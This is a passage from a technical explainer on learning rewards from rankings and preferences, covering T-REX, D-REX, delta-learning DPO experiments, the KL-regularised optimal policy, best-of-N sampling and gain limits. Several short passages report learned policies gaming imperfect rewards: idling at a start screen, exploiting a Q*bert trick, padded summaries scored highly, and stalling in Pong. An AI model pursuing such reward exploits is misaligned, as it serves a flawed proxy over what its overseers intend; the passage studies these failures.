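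Syed and Schapire tested this in a driving simulator with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. A deliberately bad expert drove slowly, hit other cars 2.23 times a second and left the road 8 times a second. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm matched the expert on all three features. Syed and Schapire's drove at medium speed, had no collisions and never left the road. It learned the same behaviour without an expert, so the improvement came from knowing each feature's sign, meaning whether more of it is good or bad. When the signs are unknown, one can include each feature along with its negative, but then the algorithm is no longer guaranteed to beat the expert and goes back to copying. Comparisons can supply the missing signs. In the summary example, the preference for C over B was enough to show that covering more points is good.

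### How a ranking narrows the candidate rewards

Brown and colleagues prove two propositions about what rankings add. One uses a task with three actions. The first leads to a good outcome, the second to a bad one, and the third to a far worse one. An expert always takes the first action. A reward of 1 for the good outcome and 0 for the other two explains the expert's choices perfectly, but it misses the large difference between the two bad outcomes, which would matter if the first action stopped working. Ranking all three outcomes forces the reward to distinguish them.

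The other proposition concerns rewards that are weighted sums of features. Each comparison rules out the weights that would reverse it. In the summary example, if we know only that D is best, the weights must satisfy a ≥ 0 and b ≤ 2a. Of all directions (a, b) in the plane, 43% meet these conditions, including many that reward factual errors. Ranking all four summaries adds the condition b ≤ −a. This leaves 12.5% of the directions, all of which penalise factual errors. In general, a full ranking includes every comparison between the best policy and the others, so it cannot leave more candidates than knowing only the best policy. It can leave just as many if the additional comparisons are redundant.

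Brown and colleagues also estimate that if each random comparison eliminates half of the remaining wrong rewards, seven comparisons eliminate more than 99% of them. Real comparisons overlap far more than this in which rewards they eliminate. Once C has beaten B, another pair that differs only in the number of points covered gives the learner no new information about the signs. Brown and colleagues also give a sufficient condition for beating the demonstrator, which depends on the size of the errors in the learned reward.

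### T-REX and D-REX

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, tested whether a ranking of poor demonstrations is enough for an algorithm to outperform the best of them. They called their algorithm T-REX, for trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation, where a trajectory is a record of one attempt at a task. For each of eight Atari games, they took 12 trajectories from a program at different points in its training and ranked them by true score, which gives 66 pairs to compare.

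They then trained a neural network to output a reward for each set of four consecutive screen images, with the game score and remaining lives hidden. Adding these rewards along a trajectory gives its predicted total, and the Bradley-Terry loss compares the totals. Twelve trajectories are too few to train a network, so for most games the researchers cut out 6,000 pairs of shorter clips and labelled each pair according to which full trajectory ranked higher. The clip from the better trajectory never started earlier in the game than the other clip, which encouraged the reward to increase as the player made progress. They then used PPO to train a new policy on the learned reward for 50 million frames.

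Their follow-up, D-REX (disturbance-based reward extrapolation), generates its own ranking without human judgement. It clones the demonstrations by ordinary imitation, then replaces some of the clone's actions with random ones. In the Atari experiments, the share of random actions was 2%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, with 20 trajectories at each level. D-REX ranks trajectories with less noise higher and fits a reward to that ranking as T-REX does. Features that become rarer as the noise increases get a positive weight. The ranking relies on the assumption that the clone plays better than chance and that random actions make it worse. Brown and colleagues checked this against the true scores and found that performance fell fairly steadily as noise increased.

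The two algorithms started from different demonstrations, so the table gives the best demonstration for each. Each policy score is an average for the best of three training runs.

| Game | Best demonstration for T-REX | T-REX policy | Best demonstration for D-REX | D-REX policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,335.7 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221.3 | 59 | 94.7 |
| Enduro | 84 | 586.8 | 134 | 247.9 |
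| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | not tested | not tested |
| Pong | −6 | −2.0 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,345.8 | 850 | 22,543.8 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747.3 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,032.5 | 930 | 1,122.5 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games, and D-REX did so in six of seven. An imitation method trained on the same demonstrations as T-REX scored below the average demonstration in every game.

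T-REX also learned to make simulated robots run. Trained on demonstrations in which a robot called HalfCheetah covered at most 12.5 units of distance, the robot covered 46.9. With better demonstrations that reached 89.9, it covered 143.4, while training on the true reward gave 199.1. A hopping robot improved from 3.7 to 15.1, close to the 15.9 that the true reward gave. But a four-legged robot called Ant reached only 7.3 with T-REX, when the best demonstration reached 54.6. D-REX beat the best demonstration on both robots it was tried on, HalfCheetah and the hopper.

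When trained on recordings of novice human players, still ranked by true score, T-REX beat the best novice at Q\*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball. It scored 0 on Montezuma's Revenge, where the best novice scored 2,600, and 551 on Ms Pacman, where the best novice scored 1,360. Both games, like Hero, involve finding a way through a maze and balancing several goals. It is hard to tell from a ranking of 12 attempts which of the many differences between them mattered.

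T-REX could also learn from imperfect rankings. In another test, paid workers watched pairs of the program's games and picked the better one. The majority choice was correct for between 59% and 88% of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. It failed completely at Enduro, where accuracy was lowest, but did well at Beam Rider with only 63% of pairs correct.

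The demonstrations behind these successes, however, were very weak. In an earlier project by other researchers, the demonstrations scored 99,450 points in Q\*bert and 19,844 in Beam Rider, far above anything T-REX achieved in those games. That project added 3,400 preference labels to its demonstrations and beat the best of them in only three of nine games.

Some of the gains may also have come from learning to stay alive, which has little to do with what the demonstrators were trying to do. Brown and colleagues trained a policy that got one point for every moment it stayed alive. It scored 5,584 on Beam Rider, 69 on Breakout and 17,074 on Q\*bert, in each case more than the best demonstration given to D-REX. D-REX scored higher still, and rewarding survival achieved almost nothing on Enduro and Seaquest, so D-REX had learned more than to stay alive. In early tests, however, its policy sometimes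 sat at the start screen collecting small rewards. The researchers fixed this by adding recordings of a player doing nothing and ranking them last.

### Learning from pairs of weak responses

A preference pair in which neither response is good is the language-model counterpart of a ranked set of poor games. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, propose that such pairs can improve a model that is already better than both responses. For a pair to fit the hypothesis, the preferred response must be no better than what the model can already write, so that imitating it would not help, yet training on the preference must take the model beyond the quality of that response.

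Their experiments use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. It applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the policy itself, with β · log(π / π_ref) in place of r̂. Training therefore raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, whereas SFT raises the probability of the preferred response without using the rejected one.

In the simplest test, Geng and colleagues defined quality as the number of bold section headings in a response. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters used 5.9 on average. SFT on responses with three headings lowered this to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which a response with three headings was preferred to one with two raised it to 81.1, because the model turned nearly every word into a heading. DPO had learned the direction of the difference and gone far beyond anything in the data. Reversing the preference lowered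 the average to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged at 6.1.

They found smaller gains when the responses were compared on ordinary quality. From a public preference dataset, they removed every response from a model about as strong as Llama or stronger. For the 3-billion-parameter model, SFT on the preferred responses lowered the average over eight benchmarks from 57.8 to 54.0, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 59.0. For an 8-billion-parameter model, SFT lowered the average from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO raised it to 64.5. In another experiment, they trained the 8-billion-parameter model to prefer its own responses to the smaller model's, so no preferred response could be better than its own. DPO raised its average to 64.3, SFT on its own responses lowered it to 62.7, and reversing the preference lowered it to 63.2.

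Geng and colleagues then tried the idea at full scale on the 8-billion-parameter SFT model from the Tülu 3 recipe. The original recipe takes responses from much larger models and uses GPT-4o to choose between them, which costs about $10,000. Their version takes the preferred response from a small model and the rejected one from an even smaller model in the same family. As in D-REX, nobody judges the individual pairs. The averages below are over 11 benchmarks.

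| Preferred over rejected | Average of the model that wrote the preferred responses | Average of the Tülu model after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 preference data | – | 63.0 |

The best of the small-model pairs matched the original data. These averages make the teachers look weaker than they were, because each of the three was better than the Tülu model at some tasks. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 63.1 on a set of competition mathematics problems, where the Tülu model started at 31.2 and finished at 42.6. Scores on individual tasks are clearer evidence than the averages. On school-level word problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 66.2, below the Tülu model's 76.0, but training on its pairs raised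 the Tülu model to 79.8.

To find out what makes a pair useful, Geng and colleagues paired seven sizes of Qwen model in all 21 possible combinations and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. Performance improved as the rating gap between preferred and rejected responses widened to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data fell on the same curve. The quality of the preferred response mattered up to roughly the level of the model being trained, but higher quality added little. SFT, by contrast, helped only when the responses came from a stronger model, and the gain kept growing as that model improved. Even so, DPO with preferred responses from the 3-billion-parameter model did better than SFT on responses from the 72-billion-parameter one. That comparison may be unfair to SFT, since the Tülu model had already been through a lot of SFT.

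Training a model to prefer the better of two responses does not always improve it, and two of the 21 combinations made the model worse. In both, the preferred responses came from the 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from models with 32 or 14 billion parameters. Training lowered the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected responses. Geng and colleagues suggest that both were much better than what the Tülu model could write, so making the rejected ones less likely suppressed good behaviour.

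The labels mattered less. Using GPT-4o's choices instead of assuming that the larger model's response was better lowered the average only from 63.4 to 62.9. GPT-4o agreed with that assumption in 80.5% of pairs. The recipe also raised the average of another model, OLMo 2, from 50.0 to 55.0, while that model's original preference data raised it to 54.8.

Geng and colleagues prove that the effect can occur in a simple classification problem, where a student learns to favour one teacher's labels over a weaker teacher's. The teachers' contributions cancel where they agree, and the stronger teacher is right more often where they disagree, so the difference between them points towards the correct labels on average. With many dimensions, the teachers' errors are almost unrelated to the student's and seldom reinforce them. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, at least 90%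 of random teacher pairs can improve the student once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

The improvement may be tiny, however. If the errors are completely unrelated, the formulas in the proof give the student a best attainable accuracy of about 80.2%. With much longer training, its accuracy would fall towards 57% as the teachers' errors came to dominate. The proof explains why training on a weak pair can move the student in the right direction, but does not account for gains as large as those of the Tülu model.

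### When the ranking holds above the range of the data

A reward fitted to poor responses may not rank good ones correctly. In the summary example it did, because points and errors varied separately in the comparisons and each additional point was as valuable in summary D as in the weaker summaries. Either condition can fail in other cases.

Suppose all the summaries that labellers compare use ten words for each point they cover, so A and C have 20 words each and B has 10. A reward model that gives 0.1 per word then fits the comparisons just as well as one that gives 1 per point covered. Both models also give the same reward to D, which has 40 words. Now take a padded summary that spends 60 words on two points. Its true quality is 2, but the word-counting model gives it 6 and predicts that labellers would prefer it to D 88% of the time, when they would actually prefer D 88% of the time. OpenAI's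 summarisation reward model had a milder bias of this kind.

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, state the requirement formally for rewards that are weighted sums of features. If the data vary the features in every direction, enough prompts determine the weights exactly. If the data lack some direction, such as longer text with no additional points, exact recovery is impossible. The policy can still do well if the features that arise later lie mostly in covered directions. As coverage improves with more data, the bound on the policy's shortfall shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of prompts. The analysis assumes that the true rewards of responses are available in training, so learning a reward model from comparisons adds further difficulties. In the uncovered directions, the reward model's scores depend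 on the network's inductive biases.

Even if a reward model has correctly learned that a feature improves answers, too much of that feature can make them worse. Three headings may be better than two in a long answer, but 81 would make it unreadable, and comparisons between answers with two and three headings don't show how many are too many.

Pong gives a more natural example. The first player to reach 21 points wins, and T-REX was trained only on demonstrations that lost. Among losing players, a longer game usually means a closer one. Brown and colleagues found that the learned reward was higher for long games without a clear winner. Optimising it produced a policy that scored −2, nearly a draw, compared with −6 for the best demonstration. But a player good enough to win easily would finish sooner and get less reward. D-REX started from demonstrations that won on average, but its policy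 lost, possibly for the same reason.

Brown and colleagues also tested extrapolation by comparing the learned reward with the true score on trajectories better than any demonstration. The two matched well in five of the eight games and less well in Pong, Hero and Q\*bert. A high score does not prove that the reward extrapolated correctly. Despite the weaker match in Q\*bert, the policy scored about 40 times as much as the best demonstration, because it found a repeatable trick for luring an enemy off the edge of the board.

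New comparisons can repair some of these failures. If labellers saw the padded summary next to D, their choices would contradict the word-counting reward. OpenAI's comparisons of summaries from later policies served this purpose by giving the reward model data on the kinds of summary that optimisation was producing.

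## What maximising the reward does to the outputs, and how large the gain can be

If the learned reward is correct, r̂ equals r* for every response, and we can write r for both. We can then calculate exactly which policy the optimisation moves towards and how much better it is than π_ref. Real reward models contain errors, so this improvement is an upper limit on what RLHF achieves in practice.

### The optimal policy

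For a single prompt, the policy that maximises E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β )

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this is the optimum, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x)

Substituting this into the objective gives, for any policy π,

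E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term on the right does not depend on π. The second term is zero if π = π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the only optimum. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives the identity in this form. The solution is older than RLHF, and *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) traces it to reinforcement-learning work from 2010.

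Optimisation therefore multiplies the odds of one response against another by exp(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference between their rewards. At β = 1, a one-point lead multiplies the odds by 2.7. At β = 0.05, which Stiennon and colleagues used, a 0.1-point lead multiplies them by 7.4.

Here is the effect on the four summaries of the beach post, assuming SFT has copied the demonstrators perfectly (π_ref = π_D).

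| Policy | A (r = 0) | B (r = 1) | C (r = 2) | D (r = 4) | Average quality | K (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 30% | 40% | 25% | 5% | 1.10 | 0 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 5% | 18% | 31% | 46% | 2.63 | 0.85 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 0.2% | 2% | 8% | 90% | 3.77 | 2.44 |

Both optimised policies beat the average demonstration, which is worth 1.1. Against the matched demonstration, the β = 1 policy wins 71% of the time and loses 11%, and the β = 0.5 policy wins 92% and loses 1%. Neither policy beats the best demonstration if the dataset contains a D, because a D is worth 4 and no policy can average more than that. But a small dataset may not contain one. Ten human summaries of this post would include no D about 60% of the time, and the best of them would then be worth at most 2, which both policies exceed on average.

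Low-temperature sampling fits the same formula. Raising π_ref to the power 1/τ is the same as multiplying it by exp( (1/τ − 1) · log π_ref ), so low-temperature sampling optimises a reward equal to the response's log-probability under π_ref. This is why it favoured B, the most common summary, over D, the best one.

Without the KL penalty, the optimal policy would always give the response with the highest reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They regard it as a flaw even when the reward is perfect, because the model loses its variety and its probabilities no longer express uncertainty. They interpret π* as the result of Bayesian updating, with π_ref as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence.

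If only average quality mattered, though, always writing D would be ideal. That policy averages 4 and has a KL divergence of log 20 = 3.00 nats from the reference policy. With the penalty at β = 1, it scores only 4 − 3.00 = 1.00 on the objective, below the reference policy's 1.10 and the optimum's 1.79. So when the reward is correct, the penalty always lowers average quality, and it can be justified only by variety, by preserving the model's other abilities, or by the errors that real reward models make.

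### Two targets and two directions

By the identity above, maximising the objective is the same as minimising KL(π ‖ π*), whereas SFT minimises KL(π_D ‖ π). Both methods therefore fit the policy to a target distribution, but they use different targets and different divergences. SFT uses the forward KL divergence, with the target first, and RLHF uses the reverse, with the policy first.

The choice of target affects quality more than the direction of the divergence does. A policy flexible enough to match its target brings the divergence to zero in either direction, and then averages 1.1 if the target is π_D and 2.63 if it is π* at β = 1. Korbak and colleagues cite Generative Distributional Control as evidence that RLHF does not depend on the reverse direction. This method minimises the forward divergence from a reward-based target and gets comparable results.

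The direction of the divergence matters when the policy cannot match its target. Suppose that two styles of summary are equally good but a mixture of them is bad, and the target gives each good style 49.5% and the mixture 1%. Suppose also that a weak model can only write all three equally often, or write one good style 98% of the time and the others 1% each. The forward divergence is 0.36 for the even spread and 1.59 for the concentrated policy, so SFT would produce the even spread, which writes the bad mixture a third of the time. The reverse divergence is 0.91 for the even spread and 0.63 for the concentrated policy, so RLHF would produce the concentrated policy, which almost never writes the mixture or the other good style.

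There is also a practical reason to minimise the reverse divergence: it requires only the policy's own responses and their rewards. Minimising the forward divergence requires samples from the target, π*, and *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) points out that nobody has them. The paper also argues that models trained by reinforcement learning tend to settle on one way of solving a problem because they minimise the reverse divergence.

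The training steps differ accordingly. Let ∇ log π(y | x) be the direction in which to change the model's parameters so that y becomes more likely. On average, SFT and reward optimisation move the parameters along

SFT: E[ ∇ log π(y | x) ], with y ∼ π_D(· | x)

reward optimisation: E[ r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ], with y ∼ π(· | x)

SFT gives every demonstration the same weight, while reward optimisation weights each of the policy's own responses by its reward. Subtracting β · log(π/π_ref) from the reward adds the KL penalty. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) derives the popular algorithms from this reward-weighted update. Subtracting the average reward for the prompt makes the update less noisy without changing its expected value, and below-average responses then lose probability. PPO trains a second network to estimate that average.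 Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) instead samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each with the group.

### Is RLHF itself a form of imitation?

In *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* (ICLR 2025), Xiao, Yuan and colleagues argue that RLHF is itself a form of imitation, and that it imitates π_chosen, the distribution of responses that labellers preferred.

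Their argument starts from a policy proportional to π_ref · exp(r̂), which is the RLHF optimum at β = 1. They choose r̂ by ordinary imitation, so that this policy gives high probability to the preferred responses. The loss for a preferred response y_w is

−r̂(x, y_w) + log Σ π_ref(y | x) · exp( r̂(x, y) )

The sum is impractical to compute because it covers every possible response. Xiao and colleagues therefore replace π_ref with a distribution that gives probability one half to each of the two responses in the pair. Apart from a constant, the loss then equals the Bradley-Terry loss used to train reward models. The reinforcement-learning stage fits the policy to the result by reverse KL. They conclude that at β = 1 the policy ends up equal to π_chosen, and that SFT on the preferred responses should in theory reach the same solution. They attribute SFT's worse performance in practice to limited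 data and computation, which make the direction of the divergence matter.

The reverse-KL step is correct, but replacing π_ref changes the solution. Suppose π_ref generates both summaries in each pair and labellers choose between them according to the Bradley-Terry model. D then makes up 9% of the preferred summaries, and a perfect imitator of π_chosen averages a reward of 1.45. The RLHF optimum at β = 1 produces D 46% of the time and averages 2.63. Both figures assume unlimited data and computation, so a shortage of either cannot explain the gap.

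Better labellers could not close the gap either. When both responses come from π_ref, a response can be at most twice as common among the preferred responses as it is under π_ref, and reaches that limit only if it wins every comparison. For D the limit is 10%, whereas optimising the reward can bring D as close to 100% as the penalty allows. The substitution also affects the learned reward. With the original loss, D would lead A by only 1.2 points, but the Bradley-Terry loss recovers the true lead of 4.

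SFT could in principle reach the same policy as RLHF if each demonstration were weighted according to its reward. Weighted imitation converges to a policy proportional to π_D · w, which is π* if w = exp(r/β) and π_ref = π_D. At β = 1, each D would have to count 55 times as much as each A. The improvement over unweighted imitation would come entirely from these weights.

### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N approximates π* without training the policy at all. It draws N responses from π_ref and keeps the one with the highest reward. Let F(y) be the probability that a response from π_ref scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. All N responses score no higher than y with probability F(y)^N, so if no two different responses have the same reward, best-of-N returns y with probability

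F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N

With N = 16, the result is D unless all 16 draws miss it, so D has a probability of 1 − 0.95^16 = 56%. C has a probability of 44% and B 0.3%. The average quality is 3.12, which clears the average-demonstration bar. Best-of-16 also clears the matched bar, winning 84% of the time and losing 2%, but it falls short of the best demonstration if the dataset contains a D. Its K is 1.58 nats. The optimal policy with the same K would average 3.25, so best-of-16 achieves 94% of the gain possible at that K.

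The KL divergence of best-of-N has a well-known formula. If there are no ties and rewards vary continuously, every response has a rank u between 0 and 1 under π_ref, where 0.9 means that it beats 90% of responses. Best-of-N multiplies the probability density at rank u by N · u^(N−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over best-of-N's own responses, for which log u averages −1/N. Therefore

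K = log N + (N − 1) · (−1/N) = log N − (N − 1)/N

For N = 16 this is 1.84 nats. The formula is in general only an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, although many papers had treated it as always exact. If a model has only two equally likely responses, K cannot exceed log 2 = 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as N increases. In the four-summary example, K is 1.58 nats, while the formula gives 1.84. The formula is accurate for longer texts, where any exact wording is improbable. If no response has a probability above one in a million, the error at N = 16 is at most 0.0005 nats.

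Since K grows with the logarithm of N, moving far from π_ref by sampling takes a very large N. According to the formula, best-of-N would need about 3.3 million samples per post to move the 14 nats that OpenAI's larger summarisation policy moved. Without ties, best-of-N loses to a fresh response from π_ref only if that response is the best of all N + 1, so it wins N/(N + 1) of the time, or 94% for N = 16. Beirami and colleagues prove that its win rate can never exceed N/(N + 1).

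Best-of-N comes close to the optimum because the factor u^(N−1) is itself an exponential, exp( (N − 1) · log u ). Best-of-N is therefore exactly optimal for a reward that rises in proportion to log u. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that this is the only reward, up to an added constant, for which best-of-N equals π*. Such a reward has a maximum, and lower values become exponentially rarer. Real models have a finite set of responses, so the match is never exact. But Balasundaram and Rameshwar also prove that the divergence per token between best-of-N and π* approaches zero as responses get longer. They assume that each token depends on a limited stretch of earlier text, that the reward is a sum of local rewards, and that N grows exponentially with length.

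Other sampling methods approximate π* more closely. Soft best-of-N picks one of the N candidates at random, with probability proportional to exp(r/β). According to *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), the relative difference between the method's average reward and that of π* shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of candidates. In the calculations in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), it almost exactly achieves the optimal trade-off between reward and KL divergence.

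### The square-root ceiling

The identity for π* also limits what any method can gain with a budget of K nats. Since KL(π ‖ π*) cannot be negative, every policy that uses K nats satisfies

E_π[r] ≤ β · K + β · log E_ref[ exp(r/β) ], for every β > 0

where E_π and E_ref are averages over the responses of π and π_ref. Let μ be the average reward under π_ref and subtract it from both sides. Suppose that the reward's tails under π_ref are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, in the sense that log E_ref[ exp((r − μ)/β) ] ≤ σ²/(2β²). Then

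E_π[r] − μ ≤ β · K + σ²/(2β)

This holds for every β, so choose the one that makes the right-hand side smallest. That is β = σ/√(2K), where both terms equal σ · √(K/2), and so

E_π[r] − μ ≤ σ · √(2K)

Doubling the maximum gain therefore takes four times the KL budget. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves this result and points out that a better algorithm cannot exceed the limit. A larger gain from the same KL budget requires a reward with heavier tails under π_ref.

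If the reward has a normal distribution under π_ref, the optimal policy reaches the ceiling exactly. It shifts the reward distribution up by σ²/β without changing its spread, and its KL divergence from π_ref is σ²/(2β²) nats. Best-of-N gains slightly less than the ceiling. The table gives gains in standard deviations, with K taken from the formula.

| N | K (nats) | Gain of best-of-N | Ceiling, √(2K) |
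|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 2.69 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.44 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 3.85 | 4.05 |

A gain of 1.77 standard deviations raises the average to a level that only about 4% of the reference policy's responses reach. Sampling 10,000 responses instead of 16 takes 625 times as much compute and roughly doubles the gain.

The square-root pattern also appears during training. In a 2022 RLHF experiment, Yuntao Bai and colleagues found that average reward rose roughly in proportion to √K throughout training. Korbak and colleagues mention this result, which the Bayesian interpretation did not explain. A roughly normal reward would explain it if the policy's gain stayed at about the same fraction of the ceiling during training.

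In general, σ can be larger than the standard deviation of the reward. In the four-summary example, the standard deviation is 0.995, which would put the ceiling at 1.29 for K = 0.85, but the optimal policy gains 1.53. D scores far above the rest, so the upper tail is heavier than a normal distribution's and the bound needs a larger σ. If the reward always lies within a range of width R, then σ = R/2 is large enough, and the ceiling becomes R · √(K/2). *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) also uses this form. In the example, this ceiling is 2.60, which is valid but well above the actual gain of 1.53.

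The same inequality, with the divergence in the other direction, explains why an imitator stays close to its demonstrators' average. RLHF instead lets the policy diverge further from π_ref when doing so increases the reward enough.

### The exact gain

A bound that depends on the tails of an unknown distribution is hard to use in practice. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, found an exact expression for the gain of the optimal policy:

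E_π*[r] − E_ref[r] = β · ( KL(π* ‖ π_ref) + KL(π_ref ‖ π*) )

Statisticians call the sum in brackets the Jeffreys divergence. The proof uses the earlier equation r = β · log(π*/π_ref) + β · log Z. The right-hand side averages to β · KL(π* ‖ π_ref) + β · log Z over responses from π*, and to −β · KL(π_ref ‖ π*) + β · log Z over responses from π_ref. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the result.

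In the four-summary example at β = 1, the two divergences are 0.85 and 0.69, and they add up to the gain of 1.53. At β = 0.5 they are 2.44 and 2.91, and half their sum is the gain of 2.67. For a normally distributed reward the two divergences are equal, so the gain is 2βK, which equals σ · √(2K).

The expression still refers to π*, which nobody has before training. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore rewrite it using the reference policy alone. Let w(y) = exp(r/β)/Z, the factor by which optimisation multiplies the probability of y. Its average under π_ref is 1, so

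E_π*[r] − E_ref[r] = E_ref[w · r] − E_ref[w] · E_ref[r] = Cov_ref(r, w)

At β = 1, the factors are 0.17 for A, 0.46 for B, 1.24 for C and 9.15 for D. The gain is large because D, the best summary, has by far the largest factor.

Developers can therefore estimate the possible gain before any training by sampling responses from π_ref, scoring them and calculating the covariance. The same samples give an estimate of K, and repeating the calculation for different values of β traces the highest reward available at each budget. In the experiments, about a thousand samples per prompt were usually enough, although small values of β required more. With only 10 or 100 samples, the estimates were too low, because small samples can miss the highest-scoring responses. In the four-summary example, ten samples contain no D 60% of the time, and the estimated optimum then cannot average more than 2.

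### How close real algorithms come

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared four methods against this limit. They used a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts and a 7-billion-parameter model to give safe answers to harmful prompts. They measured gains with the same reward model that PPO, GRPO and best-of-N used, so errors in that reward do not affect the comparison. For best-of-N, they tried N up to 10,000. For the trained methods, they ran 13 to 18 settings per method and task and reported the best, leaving out two PPO runs on summarisation that were too noisy. The table shows the largest gain within the range of K that the estimated limit covered, up to 9.14 nats for safety and 7.96 for summarisation.

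| Method | Gain in safety reward | Share of limit | Gain in summarisation reward | Share of limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical limit | 2.764 | 100% | 0.387 | 100% |
| Best-of-N | 2.722 | 98% | 0.385 | 99% |
| GRPO | 2.117 | 77% | 0.282 | 73% |
| PPO | 2.084 | 75% | 0.187 | 48% |
| DPO | 1.690 | 61% | 0.218 | 56% |

The excluded PPO runs reached 0.214 at most, or 55% of the limit. At every budget, best-of-N stayed close to the limit and the three trained methods were well below it. Repeating the PPO and GRPO runs with five random seeds gave similar results.

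At high budgets, best-of-N agrees with the limit partly because of how the limit was estimated. Monteiro Paes and colleagues used 10,000 samples per prompt, which caps the estimate of K at log 10,000 = 9.21 nats. Near that value, the estimated optimum is roughly the best of the 10,000 samples, the same output that best-of-10,000 picks, so the true limit may be higher. The comparison is more informative at moderate budgets, because estimates from 1,000 and 10,000 samples almost coincide. The calculation for normally distributed rewards also supports the agreement, since best-of-N reaches 91 to 95% of the ceiling there.

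The trained methods also have a harder task, because a single set of parameters has to work for prompts the model has not seen. The limit allows a separate optimal policy for every prompt, and best-of-N runs a new search for each one. A trained model learns only from the responses it samples, and the GRPO runs drew between 4 and 64 per prompt at a time. DPO is at a further disadvantage because it learns from preference pairs and never uses the reward model used to measure its gain. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suspect a structural weakness in these methods but leave the cause open. They also acknowledge that best-of-N is impractical at the high end, where it needed almost 10,000 responses per query, compared with one for a trained policy.

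### Why the gain depends on a spread in quality

If every response to a prompt gets the same reward, all the factors w equal 1, the covariance is zero and π* = π_ref, however low β is. Best-of-N then gains nothing over a single sample. In GRPO, every response scores exactly the group's average, so there is nothing to reinforce.

When β is large, the gain is approximately the variance of the reward under π_ref divided by β. As 1/β increases, the optimal policy's average reward rises at a rate equal to the variance of the reward among that policy's own responses. In the four-summary example, this variance is 0.99 under π_ref. It is 1.81 at β = 1, where D is common but weaker summaries still appear, and 0.47 at β = 0.5, where 90% of the summaries are D. The gain levels off as fewer worse responses remain to be replaced.

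Maximising the reward can improve the policy only where responses to the same prompt differ in quality. If every summary of one post were worth 4 and every summary of another were worth 0, quality would vary widely across the dataset, but the policy could not improve, because it can only shift probability between summaries of the same post.

Reward optimisation can therefore improve more on erratic demonstrators than on consistent ones. People who always wrote C would average 2, compared with 1.1 for the original group. A policy that copied them perfectly would also write only C, so optimisation could not improve it. Optimising the policy that copied the original group would raise its average to 2.63 at β = 1.

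## Whether judging an output is easier than producing it

The gains calculated above assume a correct reward. In RLHF the reward comes from people's comparisons, so those people must recognise responses that are better than the ones they usually write. The demonstrators in the four-summary example write D, the complete and clear summary, only one time in twenty, but as labellers they would have to prefer it whenever they saw it. Producing a good output can be harder than recognising one, and researchers call this difference in difficulty the generation-verification gap.

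How much better labellers must be at judging responses than at writing them depends on which demonstrations the policy is meant to beat. A policy can beat the average demonstration if labellers can tell a person's good work from their ordinary work. To beat the best demonstration, labellers must correctly rank responses that are better than any they could write themselves, which is a much stronger requirement.

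### Early statements of the claim

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed learning a reward from interaction with the user and then optimising it with reinforcement learning. They argued that users often understand a task only implicitly, which makes it hard to write a reward function for it. The proposal relies on people recognising good behaviour that they cannot define, but these people might still be able to produce it. For example, someone who cannot say what makes a joke funny may tell jokes well.

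*Llama 2* (2023), the paper on Meta's open models of that name, reports that many of the developers at first preferred supervised training, because a written example gives the model a denser signal than a choice between two answers. They changed their minds during the project and give two reasons.

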